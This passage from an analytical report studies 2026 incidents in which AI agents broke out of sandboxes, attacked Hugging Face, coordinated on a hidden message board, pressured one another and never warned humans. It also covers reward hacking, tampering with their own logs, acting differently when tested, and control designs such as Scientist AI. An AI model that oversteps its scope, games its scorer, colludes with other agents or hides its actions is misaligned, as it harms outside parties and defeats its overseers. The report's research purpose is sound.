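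Anthropic's agents had mostly treated their targets as simulated or part of the exercise, but OpenAI's agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. METR found no case in which an OpenAI agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Many of these agents would therefore have learned nothing new from being told that Hugging Face was real and out of scope.

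The agents acted partly because other agents were doing the same. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it shouldn't do real harm, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

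The group could also restrain its members. One agent could email the owner of a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. Both accepted the board as the proper place to settle the question, even though they were using a sandbox that agents had broken into.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Participation had been about 20% until an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server. This rise is consistent with peer pressure, but agents with the same goal might also have responded independently to the same new opportunity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer the opportunity to agents that couldn't see what the others were doing.

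Some agents refused to take part, including one that read that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers and called this unethical. Another agent continued with the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

None of the agents METR studied warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it because no user was present in the test. They didn't look for a way, and some posted warnings only on the message board.

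### How work passed from one agent to another

About ten hours after one agent started the main board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent decided the newcomer could take over its research and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer thanked the older agent, called it a predecessor, and skipped an inspection that, according to the file, had already been done.

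The successor then became one of the board's main organisers. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board during its active periods, and many of the recipients passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

A human research group depends on the same kind of handover when a student leaves and another takes over the project. Such handovers make containment harder because a time limit on each run doesn't limit the whole effort. The older agent's budget was running low, but its plans continued under a newer agent that had enough budget to pursue them. The newer agent inherited the older one's findings, along with its mistaken belief about the scorer.

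### What the group could do that single agents could not

An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles the answer. Some agents used the board to get information about the scoring to others after their own runs had ended. One attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent could not have used this information, however long it ran, because getting it required submitting an answer, which would have ended the run.

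The group could also run experiments that were likely to ruin the task of the agent that carried them out. The successor had some agents act as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it had no chance of a good score anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". The agent apparently agreed. Not every agent did what the group wanted. The agent that first proposed experiments on the scorer prepared an ambitious one but cancelled it because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

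The agents' study of the unexplained restarts was the most like ordinary science. One agent reported that its machine had restarted, and others hoped to use such restarts to load the easier programs they had prepared. An agent that tried to cause a restart appears to have ended its own run, and others warned against repeating the test. Several suspected that the machines were running out of memory, until agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. One agent announced a schedule for future restarts, but it soon proved wrong. Finally, an agent set up automatic logging, which apparently revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked.

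No single agent would have seen enough restarts to test these ideas. By pooling observations, the agents could reject two wrong explanations and collect better data, as a good research group would. This supports the premise that the same abilities make agents better at research and harder to contain, because sharing results did both. It doesn't show that research agents need an unmonitored place to share results.

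The group was also wasteful and sometimes chaotic. Agents duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's files. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, got no reply and went ahead. Up to July 13, METR found no sign that the agents had achieved their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer.

METR judges that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones. This is almost logically certain for the experiments that required an agent to end its run. It is less certain for the intrusion itself, because nobody gave a single agent the same total budget for comparison.

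### How reliable the account is

OpenAI was slow to explain what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a meeting on July 23. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". On July 29 OpenAI announced an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

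Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 selected transcripts, received about 200 more and warned that these were not enough. OpenAI's own check suggested that the selection covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300.

METR tested the final set by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. A sample of 100 can't rule out that the set missed whoever wrote around 5% of the messages, but it rules out large gaps like the earlier ones.

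METR had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for people to read in six days. It had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but admits that it might have missed it. Some attacking agents had also tampered with records of their own actions, though METR found only small-scale tests of this.

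These problems affect some findings more than others. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the break-in separately before comparing their evidence, so the basic facts don't depend on METR's AI analysis. The findings about motives depend both on that analysis and on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not be the real cause of what they did. The account of the agents' excitement at finding one another also calls for caution, because METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the group was.

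There are also good reasons to question the inquiry's independence. OpenAI chose the period under review, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some technical details and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It also acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

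However, METR asked for better data and got it, and it published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It also says that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR seems to have been free to reach its own conclusions, but only from the evidence OpenAI gave it.

The review period matters most for the question of memory. It ended on July 13, and METR examined almost nothing from before July 7. METR's findings therefore support the account of the second board and the attack on Hugging Face. The public has only OpenAI's account of the protein file, the growth of the first board in training, and the later model's use of the leftover keys.

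## Whether ability, training or faulty setups caused the incidents

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a proxy they all shared. Many of them were working on impossible tasks, with the usual safeguards switched off. Their training had rewarded similar behaviour, and they found previously unknown software flaws. People who explain the intrusion tend to name one of these facts as the cause.

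### What counts as a cause

An incident would not have happened without its necessary causes. A sufficient cause would have produced the incident whatever else was true. A contributing cause made it more likely, other things being equal. If I is the incident and C is the suspected cause, then:

- C is necessary if P(I | not C) = 0
- C is sufficient if P(I | C) = 1
- C contributes if P(I | C) > P(I | not C)

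A forest fire needs both fuel and a spark, and neither is enough alone. Wind makes a fire more likely, but fires also start without it.

Two people can name different causes of the same incident and both be right, but they will disagree about whether fixing the setup will prevent the next one. A developer can close an open network connection in an afternoon. If the main cause was the agent's ability, though, a more capable agent will find another way out.

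Researchers have tested different models in the same setup and the same model in different setups to separate the causes. Nobody has yet published a comparison that isolates training, which would require two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training rewarded crossing boundaries.

### An ordinary security failure

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denies that the agent in the Hugging Face case ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026). He thinks the agent simply cheated, and that letting it get that far was "probably slightly reckless". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues.

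Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, with no malicious goal implied. He adds that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn's argument is stronger, because the assignment was to attack one particular program and many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Woodward is still right that the underlying goal, a passing score, came from OpenAI.

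OpenAI's own findings support the case that there was a security failure. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the proxy as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

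As in the Hugging Face case, a persistent model at AISI faced an impossible task, but AISI's more secure setup kept it out. The task was impossible because AISI had accidentally misconfigured one of its security tests. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered an alert and failed. AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less securely built.

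Setups can also change what agents try to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

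Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, so these results don't measure peer pressure alone. But on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. The agents seem to have learned something more general than one method.

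Vaid's experiments help explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face once others had. They also suggest that ability doesn't explain everything, because the experiments changed the shared record while keeping the models the same.

Still, faulty setups alone were not enough to cause the worst incidents. In the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI's earlier models failed to get past the sandbox and gave up on the pull request, while the long-running model got out. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who previously worked at Meta, calls OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and says the industry has done it for years, but he thinks models have become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. He also thinks OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world.

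Whether a sandbox counts as faulty depends partly on how capable the agents inside it are. OpenAI's proxy had flaws, some of which neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. If the agents hadn't been able to find the flaws, the proxy might have run for years without anyone calling it a security failure. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

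### What training rewarded

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had produced during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. The agent found a way into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied the library into its answer. The copy matched, so the training process rewarded the agent.

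Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and it too received a reward.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Agents were especially likely to probe when they lacked a tool or connection they expected. Cheating in general also became more common over the training runs involved.

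A simple model shows why broken tasks are such bad teachers. Suppose an agent can take an honest route with average reward R_h or a shortcut with average reward R_s, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by

e^(η(R_s − R_h))

where η sets the speed of learning. On an impossible task the honest route earns nothing, so let R_h = 0 and R_s = 1. With η = 0.1, an agent that starts by taking the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts will take it half the time after about 69 rounds. If the honest route works 90% of the time, reaching the same point takes about 690 rounds. Real training is much messier, but the direction is the same: agents learn shortcuts fastest where nothing else works.

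Training may also have encouraged the agents to communicate. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes some of them carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

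These trends fit the training explanation well but don't prove it. Models become more capable during training, so they might find more ways to probe their surroundings even if no probe earned a reward. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training with the rewarded boundary crossings removed and checking whether probing still rises. The evidence also comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for deeper inquiries into serious incidents. The Decoder reports that these inquiries would look for the agents' underlying motives.

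Those who blame the incidents on ability can reply that nobody knows how to reward ingenuity without also rewarding some cheating. OpenAI makes a similar point, noting that developers often want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

The difficulty is partly one of arithmetic. Suppose a grader catches 20% of improper shortcuts. An undetected shortcut earns 1, a detected one earns −P, and giving up earns 0. The shortcut then pays on average unless

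0.8 − 0.2P < 0

so the penalty P has to be greater than 4. Now suppose the grader also mistakes 5% of honest but unusual solutions for cheating. With a penalty of 4, such a solution earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average, while a conventional solution that never arouses suspicion earns 1. The agent learns to avoid cheating and also learns to be a little less inventive.

A better grader would reduce this drawback, and the worst behaviour should be the easiest to recognise. Reading the version history may be cheating in one task and good practice in another, but taking control of a machine to change the time on a post is easy to judge. A grader that checks only the finished post will miss it, while one that checks the trajectory has a good chance of catching it. The reply is therefore stronger for petty cheating than for the boundary crossings that matter most for containment.

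### Whether more capable models cross more often

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, Rogero (2026) writes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. In the AISI results described earlier, more capable models did not clearly make more attempts. AISI ran each model 475 times, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the rates for its three OpenAI models are statistically indistinguishable. The Next Web reports a rate of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Among these four models, only the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 (14.1%) is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

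Rogero's claim about sophistication and AISI's finding about frequency can both be true. Let t be the chance that an agent tries to get past a barrier, and s the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of a breach is then

t × s

Skill mainly affects s, while training and instructions mainly affect t, the agent's propensity. For ability to make breaches unavoidable, t would have to stay high in capable models, or at least fall too slowly to offset the rise in s.

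After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. When OpenAI replaced the bare research setup with the instructions and software it uses in its products, without changing the model, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and the Codex setup in another.

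This reduction is the best evidence against the view that a model with these skills must behave this way, but it doesn't alone show how many tasks the model still solved. If OpenAI's production setup also made the model give up on ExploitGym, the boundary crossings would have fallen because the model was doing less work.

An outside study found a much smaller effect from instructions alone. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behaviour and included a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, about a fourfold reduction. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is more worrying for containment.

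For four models, the instructions seemed to increase cheating, but each model made only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one or two runs could account for the increase. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changed both the software and the instructions and counted only attacks on infrastructure. Still, a developer who only adds a rule to the prompt shouldn't expect a hundredfold improvement.

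### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent has to free up space in a shared software store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

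| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable public models have the lowest cheating rates in this table. The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also suggests that a developer can reduce cheating while ability rises. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that ability by itself makes agents cheat. The large differences between developers suggest that training matters, although the models differ in many other ways.

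The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, sits on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first. Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes its data.

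### Low rates over millions of runs

At a rate of 0.8%, a million similar runs would produce 8,000 cases of cheating, and a further hundredfold reduction would still leave 80. Most of these cases would probably be harmless, like much of what Gray Swan counts. Serious cases are much rarer, but they still happen. The first three incidents that Anthropic found came from about six of 141,006 runs, or roughly 0.004%.

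Tests of ordinary size can't detect rates that low. If a model never cheats in n independent runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 125 runs without cheating, for example, the rate could still be 2.4%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without cheating.

Runs that can see one another are a separate problem. Suppose 1,200 agents share a workspace and each has a 0.8% chance of cheating on its own initiative. The chance that none of them does is

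0.992^1200 ≈ 0.00007

or about 1 in 15,000. If agents then copy what they see, as Vaid found, the group's behaviour can be far worse than a test of single agents would suggest. A low rate reassures most when the runs are separate.

### Whether agents behave the same when nobody is testing them

All these rates come from tests, and some models now act differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

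The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. But if Fable 5.2 recognises some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% figure may be too low. Multiplying it by the ratio of 34% to 7% would give about 20%, though nobody knows whether that ratio applies here.

OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a related tendency, in which a model forms a picture of whoever or whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to suit. Under this definition, graders include monitors that watch a model in use. OpenAI notes that several frontier models reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting. A reward-seeking agent might behave well wherever it expects someone to check, which helps an operator who checks everything but is worrying if some of the agent's work goes unchecked.

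Asking the models afterwards doesn't establish what caused the incidents. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and that they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time.

Users report that agents also misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access, 49 as misuse of credentials and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

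### Cases that did not come from hacking tests

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the worst incidents have little to do with science. If a developer assigns an agent to break into something, it's not very surprising when the agent breaks into the wrong target.

The objection is right about severity. The break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and the fake accounts in AISI's test all came from security exercises. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found no other case as severe. Designing proteins or tuning a training recipe isn't framed as an attack, so these incidents don't show that an agent doing that work would cause comparable damage.

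But several smaller crossings began during other work. The model in the NanoGPT speedrun was doing machine-learning research when it broke out of its sandbox. The agents that started the first message board were looking for ordinary files, including a protein database. Another agent in the same training experiment, which did have internet access, searched for the protein file using a stranger's Hugging Face credential that was exposed online. The agents that took control of a machine to change a time or copied a hidden library were doing routine software tasks.

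Techdirt also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in the spring and used it as a message board for solving tasks. Some of them posed as one of the wiki's administrators. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites during evaluations and internal use unrelated to hacking.

Only the speedrun and the search for the protein file look much like science. In both, an agent met an obstacle, kept going and used something it wasn't meant to use, so this pattern isn't confined to hacking tests. Two cases are too few to show how common it is in research.

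### Which causes mattered in which incidents

The table compares six cases with the three explanations. The last column shows whether a less capable agent would probably have done the same thing in the same situation.

| Incident | Fault in the setup | Evidence about training | Would a weaker agent have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Flaw in the sandbox, conflicting instructions | OpenAI trained the model for long tasks | No, earlier models gave up |
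| Hugging Face intrusion | Shared proxy, impossible tasks, ignored warnings | Rewards for probing, more sharing of data | Probably not, since agents had to find new flaws |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open internet connection, no list of targets | Many simulated training environments | Perhaps some of it |
| AISI's fake accounts | Internet access without a stated scope | Mythos 5 did far more than the other models | Perhaps, but less persuasively |
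| Note asking for the protein file | Missing file, shared storage | Training in collaboration | Probably, since leaving a note is easy |
| False tip to the police | No rule against submitting forms | None published | Yes, a small model did it |

Every incident involved some weakness in the setup or the instructions, and correcting it would have prevented most of them, so these weaknesses are the obvious thing to fix first. Ability was necessary for the speedrun and very likely for the Hugging Face intrusion, but it made little difference to the police tip. The case that training contributed is strong for OpenAI's agents, though it rests mostly on OpenAI's own account. It is weaker elsewhere because other developers have published less about the role of training.

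Of the three versions of the argument set out earlier, the claim that research ability and boundary crossings are inseparable has the least support. In some of OpenAI's preliminary experiments, production instructions and software together reduced one kind of crossing more than a hundredfold, and some of the most capable models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. Unless those models are mostly hiding their behaviour from testers, ability doesn't determine how often an agent tries to cross a boundary. The most modest version, that the two rise together, holds between poor and competent models but seems to fail among the best ones.

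A narrower version of the common-cause claim still holds. Persistence and skill in finding flaws help an agent do research, and they also help it get past a barrier once it has a reason to try. Training, instructions and the software around the model largely determine how often it tries. A developer can therefore make each new model better behaved and still need a stronger sandbox for it, because its rare attempts are more likely to succeed.

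## Whether scientific ability can be had with less autonomy

Developers who doubt that a sandbox will contain a system can also let it make fewer decisions. A system's autonomy is the share of the steps between a question and a result that it chooses and carries out itself. The recipe agent chooses nearly all of these steps, while AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, chooses almost none.

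A biologist gives AlphaFold a protein's amino acid sequence, and it returns a predicted three-dimensional structure with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It runs no experiments, retains nothing from one protein to the next, and can't try another approach if the prediction is poor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that scientific progress doesn't always require agents.

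AlphaFold's developers had unusual advantages, though. Biologists had already chosen the question, and laboratories had spent decades measuring the protein structures that the developers used for training. Most research problems don't have so many known answers.

### A system that answers questions without acting

Bengio and colleagues want the same separation for science in general, and they call their proposed system Scientist AI. Unlike Sakana AI's similarly named AI Scientist, it would not be an agent.

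"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions a system can take) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). It argues that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in a dangerous way. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and could only give probabilities.

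One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data. It weighs each theory T by how well it predicts the data D and by how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to equal the rival's weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against theories with a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

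The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories are equally likely, and a drug has a 40% chance of being toxic under one and no chance under the other, the answer is 20%. A system that had settled on one theory would answer 40% or zero, and would be overconfident either way.

Scientist AI could also suggest experiments by looking for those expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. An experiment can't help choose between two equally likely theories if both predict the same result, but if they predict opposite results with certainty, it yields one bit of information, which is enough to tell which of the two is right. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data. The system would keep no memory between questions.

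Its main claimed advantage is that more computing power would make it both more accurate and safer, because each question has one correct probability and extra computation brings the answer closer to it. An agent given more computation also gets better at finding ways around barriers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traced the year's incidents to training AI to imitate human writing and then rewarding it for results. He expects such behaviour to get worse as AI improves unless developers change how they train it.

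### Theory and tests since 2025

LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, published a formal safety case in July 2026. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets two main requirements for training the Predictor, the component that gives the probabilities.

The training data must distinguish facts from claims. If a company writes that its drug works, the data records only that the company wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug works. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals.

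The training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game. His forecast is accurate only because he made it come true. A Predictor that learns from a fixed set of data gets no reward for influencing outcomes to match its predictions.

The paper then proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a specified harm even with a safety check on its answers:

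P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Suppose a random Predictor could cause the harm only by making nine independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance. R would then be one in a billion, and even if C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both R and C should be small, but it doesn't measure them in a real system.

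The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents that people build around a Predictor. It also assumes a way to separate facts from claims, but the paper gives only requirements for this, not a finished algorithm.

Some choices also remain outside the Predictor. Suppose a funding agency asks whether a research programme will succeed. If the published forecast is at least 50%, it will attract money and the programme will have an 80% chance of success. Otherwise the chance will be 10%. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would both be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design the surrounding software has to choose between such answers. LawZero wants that software to follow written rules that people can audit.

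An outside test shows how close ordinary models come to one property the design needs. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that should fit together. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a claim is true, the chance that its source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful or careless. If the source is careful with probability 0.7, and the claim is true 90% of the time with a careful source and 50% with a careless one, the direct answer should be

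0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such sums by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate.

None of these models had Scientist AI's training, so the best ordinary models can be nearly consistent without it. The results don't show whether that training would prevent hidden goals, which is the main reason for proposing it.

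LawZero has money to test its Scientist AI design. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia has donated computing resources. But in late November its research page listed only theory, a non-technical overview and a study of existing models, with no trained Scientist AI. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. It is therefore unknown whether the design can match an agent at research.

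### Choosing experiments and overcoming obstacles

The main objection is that answering questions is only part of research. Barnett and Gillen expect any AI capable of hard, novel science to steer towards results, because it has to overcome many obstacles that nobody foresaw. For example, a sample is contaminated, an instrument drifts, or the planned measurement proves impossible, and someone has to find another way.

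Under the Scientist AI proposal, the research group as a whole still has to be persistent, but people decide which obstacles to go around and which to respect. This makes research somewhat slower, but it puts human judgement at the points where agents crossed boundaries in 2026.

A defender can also reply that much useful work needs no contact with the world. A system asked for a better battery, for example, could work from known chemistry and choose the design that scores best in a fixed simulation. It would not need to consider how to get the battery built, and its developers would not need to reward it for what happened afterwards.

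This reply is only as convincing as the simulation is accurate. If the battery fails because of impurities that the simulation leaves out, somebody has to build prototypes and measure them. The system can still predict what will happen to a prototype without being trained to bring about any particular outcome. How practical this is depends on how many rounds of building and measuring the problem takes, since people have to do the work in each one.

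Choosing experiments for the information they yield could also reintroduce a goal. A system scored on how much it reduces its uncertainty might tamper with the source of the information, much as the recipe agent could tamper with its evaluation. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system make its predictions for an imagined world that its own computations can't affect.

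*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent, most easily because people would turn it into an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone always plays its top-rated move. Similarly, a user could ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out automatically, and feed the result into the next question. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen, intentionally or not. So a model's limited autonomy protects people only if the software around it is limited too.

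### A mathematician in a sealed room

Developers can also give agents less autonomy without building a new kind of model. For example, they could give an agent weeks of computing time to prove a theorem, with no network access. The agent could only write notes and submit proofs to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture worked in similar isolation, although people checked its proof.

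Not all four premises of the general argument hold here. The agent still needs a long search and a memory of what failed, but it can do without general tools. Its operators might want to let it test conjectures on examples. A calculator with a fixed set of functions would be safer for this than a command line, which would remove most of the benefit of the short list of actions.

The agent would also gain little by getting past the network block, since nobody has published the proof it is looking for and its operators can copy the existing literature into the sandbox beforehand. It would gain more by getting the checker to accept an invalid proof, which earns the same score as a valid one.

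Training makes this worse if the developer rewards every proof the checker accepts, including any that exploit a flaw in the checker. If the theorem is false, the sealed mathematician can earn a reward only by exploiting a flaw, which makes its task similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

A second checker would help, provided the agent never learns its results. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting an invalid proof past a checker. With 5,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly get one past the checker that gives it feedback. The second checker is run only on the final proof, so an invalid proof has only a 0.1% chance of passing it if the two checkers' flaws are unrelated. People also have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because a checker can't test whether it means what the mathematicians intended.

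The old assumptions behind containment mostly hold for an AI mathematician working in a sandbox. The agent directs its persistence at proofs, and a monitor can judge its actions one at a time because there are so few kinds. The assumption that runs share nothing is the easiest to break. If a hundred such agents worked in parallel, a shared library of proved results would speed them up, but it could also carry messages between them. Operators could reduce this risk by rewriting each result in a standard form before storing it. They should also keep other work off the same machines, so that a flaw in the sandbox exposes less.

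The output is the hardest thing to contain. Bengio and colleagues note that even a sandboxed AI can affect the world through its operators. The attack on HAWK was a mathematical discovery, and it would have been just as sensitive if a sandboxed AI had found it. Operators could reveal only whether a proof passed the checker, which would leave the AI very little room for influence. But mathematicians read proofs for their ideas, so they would lose much of what they wanted from the work.

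### What four kinds of research need

Other fields need more than a checker and some notes.

| Research | Search | Tools | Memory | Contact with the outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Long, with many failed attempts | Proof checker, perhaps a calculator | Notes and proved results | None during the work |
| Tuning training code | Many short experiments | Freedom to write and run code | Saved scripts and scores | Packages and published methods |
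| Searching databases | Broad and easy to divide | Permission to read and analyse data | Shared list of candidates | The database, or a copy |
| Running laboratory experiments | Fewer and slower trials | Instruments and materials | Records kept for months | Physical objects, through people or robots |

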